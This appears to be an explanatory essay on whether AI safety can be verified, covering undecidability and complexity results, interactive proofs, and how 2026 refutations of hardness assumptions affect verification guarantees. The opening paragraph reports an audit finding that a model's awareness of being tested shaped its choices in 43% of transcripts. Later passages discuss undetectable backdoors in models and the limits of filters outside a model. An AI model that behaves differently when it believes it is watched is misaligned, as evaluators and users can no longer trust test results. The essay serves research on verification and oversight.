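Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 also found signs that awareness of being tested affected the model's behaviour. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal state, and a judge model scored whether this awareness had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the measured failure rate.

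More realistic tests help, but bounding the rate of rare failures requires tests that are almost indistinguishable from real use. Suppose a classifier sees one conversation, equally likely to come from a test or from real use, and guesses which correctly 51% of the time. The total variation distance between tests and use is then at least 2%, so without further assumptions, the failure rate in use could be two percentage points higher than in tests. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one in a million, which is 20,000 times smaller, would require that no classifier be right more than 50.00005% of the time.

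A cryptographic digest of the weights does not solve the problem either, because the same weights produce both kinds of behaviour. The hospital can restore the assumption by judging a random sample of the answers its staff have already received. These answers come from actual use, but the check happens only after any harm has been done, and next month's questions may differ.

### Arguments from undecidability

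Some researchers argue that no algorithm could verify alignment, even with unlimited tests and complete access to a model. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) rely on Rice's theorem in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. Under this 1953 theorem, a property of what programs compute is *undecidable* if some programs have it and others lack it, meaning that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

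No general test can determine, for every program, whether it behaves safely, because such a test would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs. For any program P, one can build an assistant that first runs P and then gives a harmful answer. The assistant is harmful if and only if P stops, so a test that could always tell whether such an assistant is harmful could also tell whether P stops.

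Real computers have finite memory and real models stop after a limited number of steps, so an exhaustive search can in principle settle whether a particular system is safe. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts this for any single finite system but sees two remaining obstacles. First, the search can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Second, a guarantee for all finite hardware configurations is again undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. One can check larger and larger configurations for violations, but if there are none, the search never ends.

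The same paper proves that if a system rewrites its own code, no algorithm can always predict whether the next version will be safe, even when the current version is known to be safe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe through a rewrite, under some conditions on how the rewriting works.

### A developer who supplies a proof

These theorems are about algorithms that must give the right verdict on every program, but the hospital needs a verdict on only one. The hospital can ask the developer for a proof, check it, and reject any system that comes without one. If the proof checker is sound, this procedure never accepts an unsafe system. It also rejects safe systems whose developers have no proof, so Rice's theorem does not rule it out.

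No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, but a programmer can easily prove that a particular program does, such as one that goes through a list of 100 patients once. Melo and colleagues make the same point about AI alignment. Developers can build infinitely many provably aligned systems from a finite set of proven operations, so Melo and colleagues want the guarantee to come from a system's architecture instead of from a later inspection.

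A trained network is not built from proven operations in this sense, but a developer can surround it with parts that are. For example, a short program could stand between the assistant and the prescription system and forward only requests that a doctor has signed. A proof about this program would show that the assistant cannot change a prescription on its own, whatever the network outputs. This approach works because a signature is easy to check. However, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that filters outside a model cannot, in general, guarantee safety from harm that depends on the content of a request or an answer.

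One could require a system that rewrites itself to prove each new version safe before running it. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the system may not find such a proof in time, and that the restriction makes it less general. The restriction does limit the system, which would have to forgo every improvement it could not prove safe. But Gumbau Mezquita also classifies any system whose behaviour has stopped changing as narrow. A fixed model that could answer questions on every subject would then count as narrow, so the conflict between safety and generality is partly a matter of definition.

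### Worst inputs and worst systems

A second group of arguments concerns computing time. Yao proves that deciding whether a system is perfectly safe is *coNP-complete*. For a coNP problem, a short certificate can show that a claim is false, but there may be no short certificate that it is true. Here, a single harmful input shows that a system is unsafe. The proof turns any logical formula into a system that is safe exactly if the formula holds for every setting of its variables. A fast general safety check could therefore also quickly decide whether any such formula always holds, and most computer scientists believe no fast method for that exists.

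*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that this hardness appears even in networks with only four units per layer. It also shows that when networks repeatedly process their own output, approximating the worst output they can reach is NP-hard if the number of repetitions is modest. The problem is NEXP-hard, which is exponentially worse, if the limit on repetitions can be exponentially large, and undecidable if there is no limit. A developer can therefore limit how hard a system is to verify by limiting how long it may run.

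Yao responds to the objection that worst cases may be rare in practice, and argues that a capable system might search for unusual situations that serve its objective and that one failure might be catastrophic. This is a good reason not to rely on a system's average behaviour, but coNP-completeness concerns the worst system a verifier might have to judge, not the worst input to a given system. A developer's proof that one system is safe would also cover that system's worst input.

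Yao also extends the result to systems that are allowed a small error rate, but only if the permitted rate is below the smallest nonzero rate the system could have. With 100-bit inputs, all equally likely, one bad input gives a rate of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Yao's conclusion that a rate of one in a billion is intractable to verify for any sufficiently complex system does not follow, because the threshold falls as systems become more expressive. For a very expressive system, one in a billion is far above the threshold, and three billion tests without an error would support the claimed rate with 95% confidence if the tests matched actual use.

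### Where interactive proofs stop

Such hardness results apply to a verifier that works alone. With a prover's help, a polynomial-time verifier can check any coNP claim, because coNP is contained in PSPACE and IP = PSPACE. To prove that an assistant has no harmful outputs, the developer writes the model and a formal test for harm as a single logical circuit that outputs 1 if the model's answer is harmful. The developer then constructs a polynomial with a variable for each input bit and each gate. It equals 1 when all the gate values are correct and the circuit outputs 1, and it equals 0 for every other setting of the variables to zeros and ones. The assistant has no harmful outputs exactly if the polynomial sums to 0 over all these settings. The developer can prove this with the sum-check protocol, working modulo a prime larger than the number of possible inputs.

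The general method requires an infeasible amount of computation from the honest prover. If an assistant accepts 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, and the prover has to add up at least that many terms. A developer can avoid this only by finding a shorter argument based on how the particular system works.

The same reasoning weakens two of Gumbau Mezquita's conclusions. The first is that no verification method can be sound, complete and fast at once, assuming that P differs from PSPACE. If the safety of a fixed finite system can be decided with polynomial memory, an interactive proof of it is complete, takes the verifier only polynomial time, and can have an arbitrarily small soundness error. The impossibility result does not rule this out, because the proof allows that small error and the prover does the hard computation. The second conclusion is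 that only a general AI could supervise a general AI, so each supervisor would need its own supervisor. But a verifier in an interactive proof is much weaker than the prover it checks, so formally stated claims within PSPACE do not require this chain of supervisors if a prover has the resources to prove them.

Some questions about language models lie outside PSPACE. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer in which each position attends to exactly one other. It shows that deciding whether such a model accepts any text at all, and whether two such models accept the same texts, are both *EXPSPACE-complete* problems. This puts them among the hardest problems that can be solved with an exponential amount of memory. If "accept" stands for "answer harmfully", the first question is whether the model is ever harmful. Answering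 the second would let a hospital compare a delivered model with a trusted one.

Because IP = PSPACE, a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier only of properties that can be decided with polynomial memory. Such proofs therefore can't cover every instance of an EXPSPACE-hard property, which provably needs more memory than that, or of an undecidable property, which no amount of memory can decide.

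| Question | Worst-case difficulty | Can one prover convince a polynomial-time verifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Is a network safe on every input of limited length? | coNP-complete | Yes |
| Does one finite system meet a given specification? | Can be PSPACE-hard | Yes, if polynomial memory is enough to decide it |
| Is a simplified transformer safe on texts of every length? | EXPSPACE-complete | Not in general |
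| Is an arbitrary program safe, or a system safe on all finite hardware? | Undecidable | Not in general |

The result on transformers depends on texts of unlimited length. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct models of modest size N for which the shortest accepted text is about 2 to the power 2ᴺ symbols long. For N = 10, ignoring constants, that is about 10³⁰⁸ symbols. Every deployed model limits its input, usually to far below a billion tokens. Under such a limit, one harmful text is again a short certificate, so the question is in coNP again and an interactive proof is possible.

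### Properties without a formal statement

Großmann grants that worst-case results do not apply to every restricted system, and that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. The paper's first objection to verifying alignment, which precedes these questions, is that alignment has no stable formal statement for a proof to establish. People disagree about which values a system should follow. Even when they agree, it is hard to find out what they want and what an action will lead to. The values also change, partly because people use AI systems.

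A seller might prove in March that a medical assistant follows the current guidelines in every case. If the guidelines change in June, the proof is still valid, but it now guarantees outdated advice. The consequences of an answer can also depend on facts that nobody knows yet. In Großmann's example, an AI system helps a drug company improve a protein interaction, and a new pathogen later turns out to rely on a closely related interaction. No specification written beforehand could have mentioned the pathogen.

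This objection is harder to answer than the arguments from computability and complexity because a stronger prover cannot repair a wrong specification. Some philosophers propose aligning AI with principles that emerge from a fair process instead of one fixed set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible but notes that someone then has to define a fair process. The objection is much weaker against a claim such as "the assistant never changes a prescription without a doctor's signature", which has an exact meaning and does not require a theory of human values.

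Such claims do not automatically hold for several systems working together. Großmann cites experiments in which organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents, but followed ethical principles less well. If one hospital assistant orders tests and another schedules treatment, separate proofs about each do not show that the pair is safe. The hospital would need a claim about their joint behaviour, and each additional assistant multiplies the number of cases to cover. If each system has 1,000 possible states, two systems have a million joint states and ten have 10³⁰.

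## What the guarantees lose if a hardness assumption fails

Several theorems about verification hold only if no efficient algorithm solves a certain problem. In October 2026, AI systems refuted three well-known assumptions of this kind, and a theorem on comparing learned models uses one of them. The damage from a failed assumption depends on who was assumed to be unable to solve the problem, which may be a cheating prover, the verifier, or a defender looking for a backdoor.

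| Result | Assumption | What the assumption does | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC verification of thresholds and ranges, protocols for test scores, self-proving models | None | – | Nothing changes |
| Interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol, verification of quantum learning | Learning parity with noise (LPN) | Shows that the verifier could not learn efficiently alone | Soundness survives, but the prover may save only data |
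| Rebuilding a backdoored model from its large coefficients | Functions of log₂ n findings are hard to learn | Shows that mitigation takes less computation than learning | Security survives, but training a new model may be as fast |
| Short proofs about distributions, spot checks of a specialist's answers, proofs of inference | Collision-resistant hashing | Stops the prover from changing its committed data | Soundness fails, though longer proofs without a hash remain for some claims |
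| Published certificates for randomised algorithms | A hash function acts like a random oracle | Stops the prover from picking convenient coin tosses | Soundness fails, except for algorithms that make no random choices |
| Computations with a low-degree oracle | Short integer solution (SIS) | Stops the prover from changing its committed polynomials | Soundness fails |
| Undetectable backdoors | Secure digital signatures or hard lattice problems | Stops the defender from detecting the backdoor | Detection may become possible |
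| No efficient defence for all polynomial-size circuits | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | Hides the change from the defender | Defence may become possible |
| Limits of filters outside a model | Cryptographic assumptions | Hides harmful content from the filter | Better filters may become possible |
| Exponential work for two provers that compare models | 3SAT takes exponential time | Rules out faster provers that inspect the models | Refuted in October 2026, so faster provers may exist |
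| No fast general check that a model is safe on every input | P ≠ NP | Rules out such a check | A polynomial-time check exists |

### What would survive

A fast algorithm for LPN would let the verifier find large Fourier coefficients itself, even if the errors in its labels were not random. *Toward Quantum Advantage in Learning Parities with Structured Noise* (2026) cites a result by Vitaly Feldman that turns any LPN algorithm with running time T into one that handles adversarial noise in time T³. The verifier would still need fewer examples with a prover than without one. There are 2ⁿ parities on n findings and each label carries at most one bit, so learning a parity takes at least about n examples. The 2024 protocol finds the largest coefficient, up to a constant error, with a number of examples that does not depend on n.

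If someone learned to produce hash collisions, the verifier could use slower methods. It could ask for the full list of a distribution's probabilities instead of a digest, and it could replace some spot checks of a specialist with Chen, Kalai and Xi's proofs, which don't use a hash.

Breaking one hash function would not refute the assumption, because another might still be collision-resistant. One such function can be built from the SIS assumption. It uses a random matrix A to compress a long string x of zeros and ones to the digest Ax modulo q. If two different strings x and x′ have the same digest, then A(x − x′) = 0 modulo q. Every entry of x − x′ is −1, 0 or 1, so x − x′ is the kind of short vector that SIS assumes nobody can find efficiently.

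Some hardness assumptions are used to prove that a defender cannot do something, such as detect a backdoor in a model. If such an assumption fails, the proof no longer holds, but the defender does not necessarily gain a detection method. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues described two main kinds of backdoor in 2022. One uses digital signatures and is undetectable to a defender who can only query the model. The other is undetectable even to a defender who reads the weights, because distinguishing the planted weights from random ones means solving a lattice problem, but this result covers only a simple kind of network. A fast algorithm for the lattice problem would expose the second kind of backdoor, but an attacker could try to base a new one on a different problem.

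### The refutations of October 2026

3SUM asks whether three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes on the order of n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm runs in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above 0. The corresponding hypothesis for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), which asks for the distance between every two points in a network of n points, was that no algorithm runs in n^(3−ε) steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with running times of n^1.9992 for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's Claude discovered the underlying algorithm.

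The new exponent for 3SUM saves about 1% of the steps when n, the number of input numbers, is a million, and it halves them only when n is about 2¹²⁵⁰. These figures ignore the constant factors, which are enormous. The improvement still refutes the hypothesis, which ruled out any fixed reduction in the exponent, however small. Decades of earlier work had saved only factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of n, such as powers of log n.

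A single algorithm refuted both the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses because both problems reduce to a problem about finding triangles in networks. Researchers had taken these reductions as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams solved a version of it faster, and the reductions then gave faster algorithms for 3SUM, APSP and dozens of related problems. They could not get a similar speedup for finding four or more numbers that add up to zero.

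None of the results in the table uses 3SUM or APSP. Cryptography usually needs problems for which the time an attack takes grows faster than any polynomial, and both of these were already solvable in polynomial time. The two hypotheses are relevant to how much work a prover can save. With one message from a prover, a randomised verifier can check an answer to 3SUM in roughly n steps. Without a prover, the best method used to take about n² steps and now takes n^1.9992, so a prover still saves almost as much work as before.

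Three weeks later, the *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH) was refuted as well. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3SAT takes a number of steps exponential in the number of variables n. On 26 October, OpenAI published an algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic published its own the next day in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies formalised their results in the proof assistant Lean.

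If 3SAT can be solved in 2^o(n) steps, one of Canetti and colleagues' lower bounds no longer has a basis. Two provers who can inspect the models they are comparing might then avoid going through all 2^d inputs. The bound for provers who can only query the models still holds, because it needed no assumption. Polynomial-time provers would still be unlikely even when they can inspect the models, since they would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for 3SAT, and 2^o(n) steps can be far more than any polynomial.

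A theorem can lose its hardness assumption while the system it describes stays as hard to attack as before. OpenAI's algorithm, which is claimed to refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), has not made any actual computation faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

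### The standing of each assumption in December 2026

An attack can also become easier at certain key sizes while the general assumption survives. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two weaknesses in RSA encryption with 1,024-bit keys, an outdated size. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that one makes signatures easier to forge and the other makes keys easier to factor, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. No result in the table relies on RSA itself.

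The existence of one-way functions is the safest of the assumptions, because it holds as long as one candidate survives. One candidate comes from the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on a version of AES with 7 of the usual 10 rounds. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it is impractical because it still needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker.

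Even P ≠ NP, which was still an open question on 3 December 2026, is not known to imply that one-way functions exist. P ≠ NP means only that every fast algorithm for certain problems fails on some instances, whereas a one-way function requires instances that are hard on average and that someone can generate together with their solutions.

Anthropic's July report mentions only limited progress against collision-resistant hashing, with attacks on SHA-1 and Poseidon improving by less than a factor of ten. Researchers had already produced a SHA-1 collision in 2017. Poseidon is more relevant to verification because it was designed for use inside cryptographic proofs.

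In September 2026, *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* still relied on the 2003 algorithm of Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman for a subexponential attack on learning parity with noise. At a constant noise rate, this algorithm takes about 2^(d/log d) steps for a secret of d bits, ignoring constants in the exponent, or roughly 2¹⁰⁰ for 1,000 bits. It finds groups of examples whose strings cancel. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's method also finds triples of cancelling strings slightly faster, but a saving of that size would hardly speed up this attack.

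The problem is hard only if the noise is sufficiently irregular. Suppose a hospital's specialists guarantee at least one correct label in every batch of three. Give each label an error bit that is 1 when the label is wrong. The product of the three error bits is then always 0, which gives an equation of degree three in the bits of the secret. Treating every product of up to three bits as a separate unknown makes the equations linear. A 100-bit secret gives about 167,000 unknowns, which a computer can find by elimination. Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge developed polynomial-time algorithms of this kind for noise that satisfies a known equation.

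LPN may soon attract more attention from cryptographers. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the US standards institute NIST has chosen an encryption method called HQC as a backup in case lattice-based encryption fails. HQC's security depends on a structured relative of LPN.

**Learning with errors (LWE) and SIS.** Anthropic's quantum algorithm of November 2026 attacks lattices with extra algebraic structure, which designers use to make encryption faster. It beats earlier attacks only when the degree of this structure, which measures its size, is extremely large. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that the standardised schemes use degrees of only 256, 512 or 1,024. The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimates that attacking the smallest of the two main standards' parameter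 sets would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, but it expects the attack to improve soon. The group also mentions separate, slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and use the refutation of ETH.

The verification results in the table that use lattices rely on unstructured ones. Anthropic found no better attack on these, and the review group thinks other findings in the same release strengthen their theoretical foundation. For structured lattices of fixed rank, the new attack runs in time n^O(log n), which exceeds every polynomial. It therefore contradicts the assumption that attacks take nearly exponential time, but not the weaker assumption that no attack runs in polynomial time.

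The best-founded constructions of **indistinguishability obfuscation** need several assumptions at once. They rely on variants of LPN and on *pairings*, operations on elliptic curves that a large quantum computer could break. A successful attack on any one of these would break those constructions, but other obfuscators might still exist.

### Public scrutiny and secret attacks

Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) welcomes attacks by AI. Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that confidence should come from withstanding rigorous scrutiny rather than from an absence of attacks. Shared assumptions make this scrutiny more efficient, because when many theorems depend on LWE, every failed attack on it is evidence for all of them. A buyer can also compare guarantees, since one that needs only collision-resistant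 hashing rests on a weaker assumption than one that needs SIS. The review group wants AI companies to also publish their failed attempts, including how much effort they spent on each system.

AI may find weaknesses much sooner than people would have. HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. The attack cut the work needed to recover a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers then withdrew it from NIST's selection process. *Is public-key encryption in danger of collapse?* (Bryan, 2026) calls the whole system of public-key encryption "remarkably precarious" now that language models are working on it.

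NIST reviews schemes to find such flaws before anyone depends on them, and its review of HAWK did so. But the case also shows that two years without a successful attack are weaker evidence of security than they used to be. When many guarantees share an assumption, its failure would undermine them all at once, as happened to the problems related to 3SUM. Understanding a refutation can also take longer than finding it. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, Impagliazzo called OpenAI's first version of the ETH proof completely unreadable, so he, Paturi and Ryan Williams set out to produce one that people can follow.

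Goldwasser's argument works best when attackers publish what they find. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that they plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

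Secrecy of this kind is a particular problem for argument systems, whose soundness depends on what the prover can compute. If the seller of a model is also a leading AI developer, it may know of an attack unknown to the hospital. Attacks discovered later are less of a concern for interactive checks that have already ended. If the seller could not find collisions in 2026, an attack discovered in 2030 does not help it cheat in a check completed in 2026. A published certificate is more vulnerable because a seller could use the new attack to forge one and backdate it.

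The review group recommends combining encryption schemes that have different mathematical foundations. A hospital can apply the same idea to digests by asking the seller for two digests of the same data, one from a lattice-based hash function and one from an unrelated design. To change the data afterwards without detection, the seller would need two versions that collide under both functions.
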